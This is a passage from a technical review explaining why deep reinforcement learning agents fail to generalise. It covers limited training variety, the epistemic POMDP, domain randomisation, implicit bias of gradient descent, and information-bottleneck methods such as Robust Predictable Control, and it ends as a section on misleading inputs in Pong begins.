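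Hilton and colleagues propose the "diversity hypothesis" that networks tend to develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, training is varied enough at that level. CoinRun varies the layout of objects but uses a small set of pictures for them. The networks had sensible features for objects, while their earlier layers seemed mostly to memorise combinations of colours. One agent briefly raised its estimate of success because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background resembled a coin. The researchers call the hypothesis "highly unproven", and their attempts to add variety to the pictures did not make the early features clearer.

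### Why a few environments leave the agent guessing

An image classifier trained on limited data also makes mistakes on new pictures, but its accuracy doesn't usually collapse. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, give a formal reason why sequential decisions are harder. After training on a limited set of contexts, many possible environments are consistent with everything the agent has experienced but differ outside those contexts. At test time the agent doesn't know which of these environments it is in. So even if it sees the whole screen, which makes the task fully observable in the usual sense, it may still lack information it needs.

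Let $D$ be the evidence from training and $M$ a candidate environment. Bayes' rule turns a prior belief about environments into a posterior, $P(M \mid D)$, the probability of each candidate given the evidence. Ghosh and colleagues use it to define the epistemic POMDP, where POMDP stands for partially observable Markov decision process and "epistemic" means that the hidden part comes from a lack of knowledge. Each episode begins with a random draw of $M$ from the posterior, and $M$ then stays fixed. The full state is the pair $(M, s)$, but the agent observes only $s$. If the prior is accurate, a policy's expected return at test time equals its expected return in this new problem:

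$$J_{\text{epistemic}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

Here $J_M(\pi)$ is the expected return of $\pi$ in environment $M$. The best policy for unseen conditions is therefore the best policy for a partially observed task, even when the original task is fully observed. More training environments narrow the posterior. Once some policy is best in every remaining candidate environment, the agent no longer needs to identify which one it is in.

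An image-guessing game shows what goes wrong before that point. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to name it. It loses one point for each wrong guess and must keep guessing about the same picture until it is right, which ends the episode. *Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021), an article that explains the paper to a wider audience, gives the example of a picture that could be a T-shirt or a coat. Suppose the training evidence makes T-shirt 60% likely and coat 40% likely.

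In training, the agent can learn the right name for every picture, so the best policy answers correctly at once and never needs a second attempt. On a new picture, a standard DQN without memory sees the same input at every step and so repeats the same answer. If it mistakes a coat for a T-shirt, it answers "T-shirt" forever. As a result, it never succeeds on 40% of new pictures. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless run of wrong guesses has a return of $-1/(1-0.99) = -100$, so the average return on new pictures is −40.

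A policy that remembers its wrong guesses and eliminates them tries "T-shirt" and then, if necessary, "coat". It always succeeds, and it needs $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2 = 1.4$ guesses on average, for a return of −0.4. Both policies make the same first guess, so their returns of −40 and −0.4 differ only because of what they do after a mistake.

An agent without memory can still avoid endless failure by guessing at random. If it chooses label $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, and the label is correct with probability $p(y)$, it needs $\sum_y p(y)/\pi(y)$ guesses on average. This average is smallest when $\pi(y) \propto \sqrt{p(y)}$. In the example, this means guessing "T-shirt" 55% of the time and "coat" 45% of the time, which takes 1.98 guesses on average, only slightly fewer than the 2 needed when tossing a fair coin.

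Ghosh and colleagues ran the game with 10,000 training pictures and a limit of 20 guesses. A DQN, a variant that guessed at random after its first mistake, and an agent that worked by elimination all did equally well in training, but the DQN did worst on new pictures. Agents can get stuck in the same way in the maze games researchers use to test generalisation, because an agent that walks into a wall sees the same picture again and repeats the move.

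Two research groups could therefore report different gaps for the same network if one sampled actions from the policy's probabilities and the other always took the most probable action. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) recommends that papers state the action rule with every gap they report and give the score of random play on both the training and test levels.

The theory also helps explain which inputs a policy learns to rely on. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper that can find the otters either by reading a hand-drawn map or by peeking through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it misreads more than 5% of maps in new zoos, peeking would work better there. The map always shows where the otters are, but the robot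 hasn't seen enough maps to read new ones reliably, and its training score gives no sign of this.

Rare mistakes can also outweigh frequent successes. In a simple case adapted from one of the paper's proofs, an action earns 1 point per step in 99% of the possible environments and loses 200 in the other 1%, while doing nothing earns zero. Always taking the action is optimal in 99% of environments but loses an average of 1.01 points per step across all of them. An agent that chose between acting and doing nothing with equal probability would lose half as much.

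Ghosh and colleagues designed an algorithm called LEEP from this theory. It trains four policies on overlapping random selections of the training levels and penalises each for straying from their combination, which keeps any action that at least one of them gives a high probability. With 200 training levels, LEEP beat PPO on unseen levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training levels in *Maze*, PPO's test score fell during training until it was worse than that of its untrained starting policy, a decline that LEEP avoided.

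The researchers chose the four games because earlier work had found large generalization gaps in them, so LEEP might help less elsewhere. They also call LEEP's approximation of the posterior crude, and nobody can calculate the exact posterior for a game played from images. Still, LEEP generalized better than PPO after training on the same levels, so the harm from limited variety depends partly on how the policy acts under the uncertainty it creates.

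### Randomising what the robot sees

Robotics researchers often need an agent to work in only one real environment, such as a particular kitchen, but have too little time to train it there. A common approach is domain randomisation, in which the agent trains in a simulator that randomly varies colours, textures or physical properties. Researchers hope the real world will then look like one more variation.

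*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) examines what this does to an agent. The researchers trained agents to reach for a red ball with a simulated robot arm, either Fetch or Jaco, using camera images. Some agents also received readings from the arm's joints. For half of the agents, the simulator changed the colours and textures of everything except the ball at every time step. The researchers then tested all the agents with the simulator's plain graphics and with several changes never seen in training. The table shows success rates in per cent.

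| Agent | Randomised? | Plain graphics | Red cube added | Reflective surface | Dim light | Camera moved | Arm invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, with joint readings | No | 100.0 | 24.3 | 57.0 | 32.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fetch, with joint readings | Yes | 99.7 | 96.3 | 98.5 | 98.3 | 15.3 | 2.3 |
| Jaco, with joint readings | No | 99.5 | 25.8 | 61.8 | 58.7 | 39.9 | 0.1 |
| Jaco, with joint readings | Yes | 99.1 | 97.0 | 94.6 | 44.2 | 35.6 | 91.6 |
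| Jaco, camera only | No | 99.5 | 27.4 | 73.4 | 87.4 | 39.4 | 0.0 |
| Jaco, camera only | Yes | 65.0 | 63.6 | 42.9 | 47.3 | 14.1 | 0.7 |

The last column gives some of the best evidence that variety changes which inputs a policy uses. Both Jaco agents with joint readings could have located their arm without seeing it. The agent trained on plain graphics failed almost completely when the arm became invisible. The randomised agent, which had seen the arm in constantly changing colours, still succeeded 91.6% of the time, apparently because it had learned to take the arm's position from the joints. Randomisation did not have this effect on Fetch, so it doesn't guarantee that a policy will switch to the more dependable input.

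Among agents without joint readings, Dai and colleagues found that the randomised ones relied on fewer and more reliable visual cues. They covered small patches of the image and mapped how much the network's output changed. On the Fetch task, agents trained on plain graphics reacted to patches containing distracting objects, while the randomised agent without joint readings did not. These maps are not fully dependable, and Dai and colleagues advise against relying on them alone. The randomised Fetch agent with joint readings reacted to the red cube, but the cube harmed its performance less than that of the agent without joint readings that did not react to it.

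Randomisation also had drawbacks. The randomised agents needed more experience, and the camera-only Jaco agent overfitted to the randomness. It performed almost perfectly under randomised graphics but succeeded only 65% of the time under plain ones, which should have been an easy special case. Changing the colours once per episode instead of at every step made no difference. An agent trained on a wide range of conditions may still fail in one that seems to fall within that range.

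### Variety along the wrong dimension

Critics can point out that variety seems to help only with the features that varied in training. Dai and colleagues never moved the camera during training, and nearly every agent failed when it was moved. CoinRun agents saw thousands of layouts, but the coin was always at the far right, which also matters for the discussion of misleading inputs.

The continuous-control experiments by Zhang and colleagues allow a more direct comparison, because they also added random noise to the observations at test time. On Thrower, training on 100 seeds rather than one improved the average score from −99.1 to −49.8. Under the strongest noise, the scores were −114.8 with one seed and −93.7 with 100, so the advantage shrank by more than half. On a version of Acrobot played from images, slight noise lowered the score of agents trained on 100 seeds from −83.6 to about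 −200, and agents trained on one seed also fell to about −200. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, but training from 100 starting positions did not help the Acrobot agents cope with noisy images.

The explanation predicts these results. If agents learn to ignore irrelevant features only when those features vary in training, they will treat a fixed camera position as part of the task. The remedy would be to move the camera during training. Varying one feature can also help a little with changes in others. Randomising colours helped the Fetch agents handle a red cube, a reflective table and dim lighting, none of which they had seen in training, perhaps because reflections and shadows also change colours. In CoinRun, adding coloured rectangles to the screen during training improved scores on new layouts.

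This reply saves the explanation but limits its practical value. An engineer has to know in advance what might change, and a real building can differ from a simulator in ways nobody anticipated. The explanation also doesn't account for why two agents with identical training environments learn different things. After training on 4,000 CoinRun levels, one network completed 78% of new levels and the other 96%. Something about the network or the learning process must influence which of the many successful policies an agent learns.

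### How far more environments close the gap

Many current benchmark results provide little evidence about the effect of large-scale variety, because researchers deliberately keep variety low. The Procgen experiments in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) follow the standard 200-level protocol. This makes algorithms comparable, but 200 levels is far fewer than the 10,000 that some games need. Some recent work tries to improve generalization in other ways. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) compares scores on unseen levels of 16 high-resolution Procgen games as the image grows from 48 to 112 pixels a side, and finds that agents generalize better at higher resolution.

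Studies that add environments still find benefits. *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025) trained controllers on 25, 50, 75 or 100 simulated robot bodies and tested them on new ones. Performance improved with more training bodies, but how quickly it improved depended on the network design. On sloping ground, the better design's advantage grew with the number of bodies. CoinRun showed a similar pattern between 100 and 4,000 levels.

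What counts as a new environment also matters. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between collecting more experience under fixed rules, setting more tasks under those rules, and adding environments with new rules. A new CoinRun level changes the layout but keeps the same gravity, enemies and controls, so it adds little or no variety in the rules. The near-perfect scores on unseen CoinRun levels are therefore weak evidence of how agents would perform if the enemies stopped moving.

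*Agent-World* (2026) reports one of the larger tests with varied environments, though its agents are language models that use software tools, not networks that learn a game from pixels. As the number of training environments rose from zero to 1,978, the average score on four sets of test tasks rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The largest gains came between 10 and 500 environments, and increasing the number almost fourfold after that brought smaller improvements. The generalisation gap can't be calculated from these test scores without matching training scores. The tasks may also be harder than CoinRun. But they came from separate benchmarks, whereas CoinRun's unseen levels came from the same generator as its training levels. Adding environments has come closest to removing the gap when training and test levels share a generator.

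## The second explanation: nothing teaches the agent to ignore an input

When training varies too little, many policies succeed, including some that rely on inputs they don't need. A gap in the training objective may explain why agents learn those policies. In *Robust Predictable Control*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) argue that poor robustness and generalisation are often symptoms of a deeper problem: "autonomous agents use too many bits from their environment". A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A car's lane-keeping system may receive millions of bits from its camera, but it needs only the few that describe how the car is positioned in its lane.

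The standard objective adds up rewards and includes no penalty for using information. If two policies earn the same return, training doesn't favor one that reads three pixels over one that reads the whole screen. Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks*, raise the same problem with robots, whose actions typically end up depending on all of their sensor data. They contrast this with the way people catch a ball. A fielder adjusts their running speed to keep the ball at a fixed point in their field of view, which brings them to the landing spot without estimating the wind or the ball's speed. Changes in the scenery behind the ball don't affect this method.

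The *Amidar* agent fits this account well. The game is so predictable that an agent that ignored the screen and replayed one good route would probably have lost little reward when Witty and colleagues filled in a single segment. The trained agent lost most of its reward, so it must have been reacting to something it could have ignored.

Reward does discourage some uses of irrelevant inputs. If a *Pong* agent twitched whenever the score changed, it would miss balls, and training would correct it. But the correction stops once the agent acts well in every situation it meets in training, even if its actions still depend on inputs it doesn't need.

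### Four inputs, one of which matters

A linear model with four inputs shows how this can happen. Suppose the right output always equals the first input, and the other three are irrelevant. The model computes $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + w_4x_4$, and it has two training cases, (1,1,0,0) and (1,0,1,0), both with target 1.

Gradient descent starts with all four weights at zero. At each step it adds to every weight an amount proportional to the error times that input's value, summed over the two cases. The first input is 1 in both cases, so its weight receives two pushes for every one that the second and third weights receive. The weights therefore grow in the ratio 2:1:1. When they reach

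$$w = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3}, 0\right)$$

both outputs equal 1, the errors vanish and learning stops. The weights (1,0,0,0) would also have fitted both cases perfectly. The two solutions differ only on new cases.

| Input | Right output | Gradient descent | Weights (1,0,0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0,0), in training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0,1,0), in training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0,0,0) | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
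| (1,1,1,0) | 1 | 1.33 | 1 |
| (0,1,1,0) | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

When the second and third inputs are both missing, as in the third row, the output falls by a third even though the only input that matters is intact.

This outcome follows from a general result about linear models with fewer training cases than weights. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) gives a proof that, when the cases are independent of one another, gradient descent from zero with small enough steps reaches the perfectly fitting weights with the smallest Euclidean length. In the example, the squared weights sum to 0.67 for gradient descent and 1 for (1,0,0,0). A learner that minimised the sum of the absolute weights (the L1 norm) would instead reach (1,0,0,0), where that sum is 1, compared with 1.33 for gradient descent.

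The fourth input was always zero in training, so its weight never changed. That does no harm if the weight starts at zero, but real networks start with random weights. If this one had started at 0.5, it would have stayed there and added 0.5 to the output the first time the input came on.

More training cases help only partly. Suppose there are $k$ cases, each with the first input and a different irrelevant input on. By the same reasoning, the first weight ends at $k/(k+1)$ and each of the others at $1/(k+1)$. With 99 cases, the model outputs 0.99 when only the first input is on, which is nearly right. But if all 99 irrelevant inputs are on as well, the output is 1.98, because their small weights add up to as much as the first weight.

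The example is slightly unfair to gradient descent. The two original cases don't show that the first input is the one that matters, because the second and third always add up to 1, so their sum would predict the target equally well. A learner that prefers the weights (1,0,0,0) assumes that few inputs matter. If the true rule were the sum of the second and third inputs, the right output for the input (1,0,0,0) would be 0, and that learner's answer of 1 would be further off than gradient descent's 0.67.

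### The same algorithm with a different network

The tendency to spread weight over many inputs depends on the form of the model as well as on gradient descent. In a diagonal network, each input has its own chain of weights, which multiply together without mixing with those of other inputs. The simplest version replaces each weight $w_i$ with $u_i^2$ and trains $u_i$. Each $w_i$ then grows at a rate proportional to its current size, so a small lead over other weights becomes a large one.

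In the four-input example, if every $w_i$ starts at a small value $\alpha$ and the steps are very small, the weights obey

$$\frac{w_1}{\alpha} = \left(\frac{w_2}{\alpha}\right)^2$$

throughout training, because the first weight receives twice the push. With $\alpha = 0.0001$, training ends at about 0.99 for the first weight and 0.01 for the second and third. The output for (1,0,0,0) is then 0.99 instead of 0.67, from the same two cases and the same training method.

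*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a review of such results, explains that these networks move from favouring a small L1 norm to a small Euclidean norm as their initial weights get larger. Two-layer linear networks in which every input connects to every unit favour a small Euclidean norm even when their initial weights are very small. Most early proofs assumed infinitely small training steps. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) extends the analysis to steps of realistic size and any number of layers, and relates the solution to a weighted L1 norm.

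So some network designs learn to ignore inputs without an explicit penalty. But standard RL agents don't use diagonal networks, and these results cover linear models, which are much simpler than a policy that plays *Pong*.

### Why irrelevant inputs demand more data

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, worked out what this spreading costs as the number of inputs grows. He studied supervised classifiers, and his argument turns on a symmetry. To rotate a set of inputs is to replace them with mixtures of themselves. Two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ might become $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(x_2 - x_1)/\sqrt{2}$, which carry the same information. Let $L[S](x)$ be the prediction that learner $L$ makes for $x$ after training on the dataset $S$. The learner is rotationally invariant if, for every rotation $M$,

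$$L[S](x) = L[MS](Mx)$$

In other words, it makes the same predictions whether it receives the original inputs or the mixtures. Such a learner can't favour the rule "only the first input matters" over the rule "only this particular mixture matters", so it needs enough data to rule out the mixtures. Gradient descent on the four-input model is invariant because rotating a set of weights doesn't change its Euclidean length. Rotation can change the L1 norm, however. The weights (1,0) have an L1 norm of 1, which rises to about 1.41 after a rotation of 45 degrees.

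Ng proved that for any rotationally invariant learner there is a very easy problem on which it does badly. The label is 1 if the first of $n$ inputs exceeds some threshold and 0 otherwise. To reach an error rate of $\varepsilon$ or less with at least 99% probability, the learner needs a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to $n/\varepsilon$. For logistic regression with an L1 penalty, the number of examples needed grows only with $\log n$. Going from 10 inputs to 1,000 multiplies $n$ by 100 but $\log n$ by only three.

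He also compared two versions of logistic regression on 100 training examples, with one relevant input and up to 1,000 inputs overall. The error stayed very low with an L1 penalty, but with a penalty on the squared weights, which keeps the method rotationally invariant, the error climbed quickly towards 50%, no better than guessing. The L1 version also had lower error when three inputs mattered, and when every input mattered a little but their importance declined rapidly from one to the next.

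### How far the theorem carries over to deep RL

Ng included neural networks in his theorem, provided that their random initial weights are equally likely to point in any direction, but he gave no proof for them. *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (2020) gives a short proof for any network whose first layer is fully connected, meaning that every input feeds every unit. That layer uses the inputs only through weighted sums. Rotating the inputs and the initial weights together leaves every weighted sum unchanged, and each training step preserves this match, however many layers follow.

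Many deep RL agents that receive sensor readings have a first layer of this kind. Agents that learn from pixels usually have convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image and are not rotationally invariant. Ng's theorem therefore doesn't cover the CoinRun agents or the DQN that played *Amidar*. In *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) constructed a task for which a convolutional network needs only a constant number of examples, while a fully connected network needs a number that grows with the square of the number of inputs. But a convolutional filter processes the score digits in the same way as the ball. It helps the network treat a ball the same way everywhere on the screen, but doesn't teach it to ignore the digits.

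The choice of optimiser also matters. Many deep RL programs use Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Li and colleagues list it among the exceptions to rotational invariance, but this did not help Adam ignore inputs in the linear problems that Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024) analysed in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*. Adam's path bent away from the solution that uses one input, and it learned the noise before the signal.

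A more serious objection concerns the amount of data. Lower bounds like Ng's lose their force once a learner has more examples than inputs. A stack of four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels has 28,224 inputs, and the Atari agents tested by Blüml and colleagues trained for 200 million frames. Warmuth and colleagues showed that the handicap survives if the targets are noisy. In their problem the target is the first of $d$ inputs plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the learner sees a complete set of $d$ examples $m$ times, with fresh noise each time. The error of any rotationally invariant learner is then, on average, at least

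$$\frac{d-1}{d}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + m}$$

on a scale where a model that always outputs zero has an error of 1. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and many inputs, this comes to about 0.5 after one pass, 0.1 after nine and 0.01 after 99. Learners without the symmetry, including a type of diagonal network, do much better on the same data. In preliminary tests with a three-layer nonlinear network, giving the first layer a diagonal structure also made the network less sensitive to added noisy inputs.

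The targets in deep RL are noisy, since DQN learns from its own changing estimates of future reward. The count of 200 million frames also overstates how much independent evidence an agent has. However long an agent trains on 200 Procgen levels, it sees only 200 layouts, so 200 may be the more relevant number for any feature that stays fixed within a level. The bounds don't settle this, because they assume a fixed set of labelled examples, and an RL agent's data depend on its own actions.

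Ng also drew his test examples from the same source as the training examples. His theorem implies that many networks are slow to learn which inputs to ignore, but it doesn't quantify the damage when one of those inputs later changes. In the four-input example, though, the same leftover weights would cause both problems.

### Putting a price on information

If free information is the problem, an obvious remedy is to charge for it. The usual tool is the information bottleneck, which forces a model to squeeze its input $X$ into an internal code $Z$ before using it. Mutual information measures how much the code reveals about the input:

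$$I(X;Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)}\right]$$

With logarithms to base 2, the answer is in bits. If a *Pong* agent's code records only whether the ball is above or below the paddle, and each is equally common, it carries one bit. A code that records which of 1,024 equally likely positions the ball occupies carries ten. For a prediction task with target $Y$, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Drop-Bottleneck*, write the objective as

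$$\min\ \beta\, I(Z;X) - I(Z;Y)$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of information about the input relative to the value of information about the target.

In RL, the return replaces the second term. Pacelli and Majumdar trained policies to achieve a low task cost while retaining as little information as possible about the state in their internal code. Their tests included a simulated robot that catches a ball using colour images and a gripper that picks up objects using depth images. Compared with policies trained by a standard method, the compressed policies were often much more robust to sensor noise and to irrelevant changes, such as a new texture on the brick wall behind the ball.

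A code's purpose determines what it should retain. In *Observations Meet Actions*, Gu, Cao and colleagues (2025) consider hidden conditions, such as the weight of a robot's load, that the agent must infer from experience. A code can preserve everything the agent has seen that helps identify the load, or only what the agent needs to act well. If two loads call for the same movements, a code that keeps only what the agent needs to act well can represent them identically. Gu and colleagues put a bottleneck in front of a standard RL algorithm, and the combination matched or beat the alternatives on simulated control tasks with altered physical parameters, using less experience.

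### Robust Predictable Control

These methods penalize the information an agent uses from each observation separately, or from the state at each moment. Eysenbach and colleagues noticed that this penalizes an agent too much when it can predict what it will see. While the ball in *Pong* crosses the court in a straight line, a new frame contains almost nothing the agent couldn't have worked out from the previous ones. Their method, Robust Predictable Control (RPC), penalizes only the information the agent couldn't predict.

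It begins with a limit on information. An encoder $\phi(z_t \mid s_t)$ turns each observation into a code, and the policy chooses its action from the code alone. (Eysenbach and colleagues use $s$ for states and observations alike.) Training maximises the return while keeping the information used over a whole episode within a budget $C$:

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[I(s_{1:\infty};\, z_{1:\infty})\big] \le C$$

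Nobody can calculate this mutual information exactly for a neural network, so the method uses an upper limit that it can calculate. For any guess $m(z)$ about which codes will occur,

$$I(s;z) \le \mathbb{E}\big[\log \phi(z \mid s) - \log m(z)\big]$$

A better guess gives a tighter limit. Earlier methods used a fixed bell curve as the guess at every step. RPC instead gets its guess from a learned model $m(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$, which predicts the next code from the current code and action.

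The constraint then becomes a price. With $\lambda$ as the cost per bit, the agent receives an adjusted reward:

$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \lambda\big[\log \phi(z_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1}) - \log m(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)\big]$$

Training penalizes the agent for the information in the code it extracts from the new observation, except for the part that the model predicted. The weight on this penalty starts close to zero and adjusts automatically during training, rising while the agent is over its information limit and falling when it is under.

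The reduction in the penalty is easy to calculate for a single number in the code. Suppose the encoder outputs the value 3 with a standard deviation of 1. Relative to a fixed bell curve centred on zero with the same spread, the penalty is $3^2/2 = 4.5$ natural units, or about 6.5 bits, at every step. If the curve is centred on the model's prediction instead, the penalty is zero when the model predicts 3 and about 0.7 bits when the prediction is off by one standard deviation.

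Because the penalty for using information is part of the reward, the agent can also reduce it by changing its behaviour. In a driving simulation, compressed policies overtook fewer cars and left a longer gap to the car in front, because they needed more bits whenever another car was within 15 metres. In a walking task, the compressed policy used most of its bits when a foot touched the ground, and it took longer steps. A bottleneck can't have this effect on an image classifier, because the classifier's outputs don't affect which images it receives.

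### How well the compressed policies performed

Eysenbach and colleagues first compared methods with the same information budget on six simulated control tasks, four with sensor readings and two with images. On the Walker task, where a two-legged figure learns to walk, they allowed each method 0.3 bits per observation. RPC achieved a return of 3,562. A bottleneck policy with a recurrent network, which gives it memory, achieved 1,978, and two bottleneck methods without prediction or memory each achieved about 530.

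These figures show that prediction lets an agent do much more with a small budget. Every method in the comparison had a small budget, so the figures can't show whether having one helps. The robustness tests are better evidence on that question.

In the most relevant of these tests, the simulator withheld each observation with some probability, up to 100%. RPC filled the gaps with its own predicted codes. The main baselines were standard policies that each used a separately trained predictive model to fill the gaps, and the test also included the recurrent bottleneck policy. None of the agents had been trained with missing observations. All of them scored about the same when no observations were missing, but RPC scored higher than the rest when many were missing.

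This is good evidence for the whole method, but it doesn't isolate the effect of using fewer bits. RPC trains its policy and its predictive model together, so the policy learns to stay in situations that the model can predict. The competitors' models had to predict the behaviour of policies that weren't trained to be predictable. Some of RPC's advantage may come from this match between policy and model. The budgets also varied. The running cheetah had 0.1 bits per observation and the walker had 3.0, ten times the budget in the headline Walker comparison.

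Other tests used a four-legged robot, the Ant. An adversary that nudged the robot's state could flip it over when its policy used three or more bits, but policies with fewer bits kept it upright. Policies with fewer bits also earned more reward when an adversary altered the observations. Compressed policies performed better when the researchers made the body heavier or the ground more slippery. They made these changes much larger than earlier studies had, because ordinary RL was already robust to smaller ones. Eysenbach and colleagues also reused the codes from a pushing task as building blocks for new tasks. This sped up early learning, although on the hardest task an agent that learned from scratch eventually overtook the one that reused the codes.

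The most direct way to check whether compression makes a policy ignore irrelevant inputs would be to change a colour or a background, but none of these tests did that. The closest evidence is indirect: on the cheetah task, an uncompressed policy used all 50 numbers in its code, a policy limited to 10 bits used ten, and one limited to 0.3 bits used two. Pacelli and Majumdar's brick wall experiment is a more direct test, but of a different method.

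### A guarantee that doesn't reach the tested policies

Eysenbach and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a policy can lose if its observations disappear. Let the reactive policy be the normal one, which reads each observation, and let the open-loop policy act only on predicted codes. If $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible return, then

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{open}}] \ge \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{reactive}}] - R_{\max}\sqrt{C/2}$$

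A policy that uses no information loses no return. But when $C$ reaches 2, the square root equals 1, and the formula shows only that the loss is at most the highest possible return. That is true of any policy if rewards are never negative.

The budget $C$ covers a whole episode, with later steps discounted. For a policy that uses $c$ per step, $C = c/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value Eysenbach and colleagues use as an example, the guarantee is informative only if $c$ is below 0.02.

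| Policy | Information per step | $C$ | $\sqrt{C/2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of the useful range | 0.02 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Cheetah, missing observations | 0.1 | 10 | 2.2 |
| Walker, comparison of returns | 0.3 | 30 | 3.9 |
| Walker, missing observations | 3.0 | 300 | 12.2 |

All the tested policies fall outside the useful range, the closest by a factor of five. The formula requires natural units, so if the reported budgets are in bits, converting them lowers each figure for $C$ by about 30%, which isn't enough to change the result. A smaller discount factor would bring the cheetah policy within range, but no discount factor would do so for the walker at 3.0. So the theorem doesn't explain why RPC did well with missing observations.

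Another of their theorems concerns generalisation. It treats a random environment as a mixture of fixed ones, each described by a string of $b$ random bits, and limits the chance that the policy's return in one of them differs from its average by more than $\epsilon$:

$$P\big(|R(\hat M) - R(M)| > \epsilon\big) \le \frac{C+1}{2b\epsilon^2 - 1}$$

Using fewer bits of information lowers the limit, which fits the idea that a policy can't overfit to details it never reads. With returns scaled between 0 and 1, $C = 30$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the right-hand side drops below 1 only when $b$ exceeds 1,600. Here too, the direction of the effect is more informative than the numbers.

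### What the agent gives up

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge, as their main limitation, that policies which use few bits often get less reward on the task they trained for. They think this is probably unavoidable. For example, a driver who never overtakes arrives later. They add that the states which teach an exploring agent the most may be the hardest to compress, so a penalty on using information could discourage it from visiting them. They suggest collecting as much information as possible during exploration and limiting only what the final policy uses.

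A badly designed penalty on information can do harm without any benefit. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) compares two bottlenecks in robots that follow written instructions, using LIBERO, a set of simulated household manipulation tasks. The first uses the instruction to select a limited number of pieces of visual information to pass to the part of the network that generates actions. It raised the average success rate from 83.2% to 97.0%. The second adds a standard information penalty to every piece of visual information, and it lowered success with or without the first.

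Some ordinary RL algorithms already mildly penalize the agent for using information from its observations. A common technique rewards the agent for varying its actions. Eysenbach and colleagues show that this amounts to a bottleneck on the action, because an agent that has to act almost at random can't let its actions depend closely on what it sees. They suggest that this hidden compression may account for some of the technique's known benefits. The technique's success in CoinRun fits the suggestion but doesn't confirm it, since varied actions also make the training more varied.

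The idea extends to agents that learn by copying a demonstrator. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) derives a limit on how badly such an agent can do on new tasks. The limit depends on how much information about the particular task the demonstrator's internal representation contains. On this account, a demonstrator who knows less about the task can be the better teacher, because the agent has less task-specific behavior to copy.

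### Few bits can still mean many inputs

The phrase "too many bits" confuses how much information a policy uses with how many inputs it depends on. In Tang and Ha's cart-pole experiment, the network received each sensor reading twice, and it failed when noise replaced the duplicates. Penalizing the policy for each bit it used would not have prevented this. The two copies were always identical in training, so a code based on their average carried as much information as a code based on one of them. The policy could have met even the strictest limit on bits and still depended on both copies.

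The L1 norm has the same blind spot. Weights of (1,0) and (½,½) on two identical inputs both add up to 1, so the penalty doesn't distinguish between them. Kim and colleagues' method does. It learns a probability $p_i$ of dropping each feature and charges approximately

$$\sum_i H(X_i)(1-p_i)$$

where $H(X_i)$ is the information in feature $i$ on its own. A feature that carries 3 bits and is dropped 90% of the time costs 0.3. Two identical features cost twice as much as one, so the method has a reason to drop the duplicate. It operates on features that a network has already extracted, not on raw pixels, and Kim and colleagues tested it mainly as an aid to exploration in mazes with distracting noise on the screen. Other researchers have tried charging agents for each observation they request, or learning masks that hide parts of the image.

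An agent that uses little information can still play badly in new conditions. The *Amidar* agent that replays a memorised route uses no information from the screen. A change of colour could not affect it, but it would walk into an enemy whose timing had changed. A penalty per bit is also the same for good and bad information. In *Pong*, reading the height of the opponent's paddle takes no more bits than reading the height of the ball, so the penalty gives an agent no reason to prefer the ball.

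## The third explanation: misleading inputs that work during training

A *Pong* agent that follows its opponent's paddle has learned to select among its inputs, but it has selected the wrong one. The third explanation is that many failures are of this kind. Training favours any input that predicts reward in the training environments, even if it does so only because of a correlation that can break.

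This explanation depends on the difference between correlation and cause. Moving only the ball would change where the agent needs to put its paddle, but moving only the opponent's paddle would not. In training, however, the ball and the opponent's paddle move together, so a policy that tracks either one earns about the same reward.

### The *Pong* agent that follows its opponent

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues discovered this habit while building SCoBots, agents whose decisions people can read (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024). Blüml and colleagues later tested these object-based agents on changed Atari games. The researchers who built SCoBots first train a small neural network to choose an agent's actions, then convert it into a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests. In the *Pong* position they examined, the tree's choice depended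 on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball.

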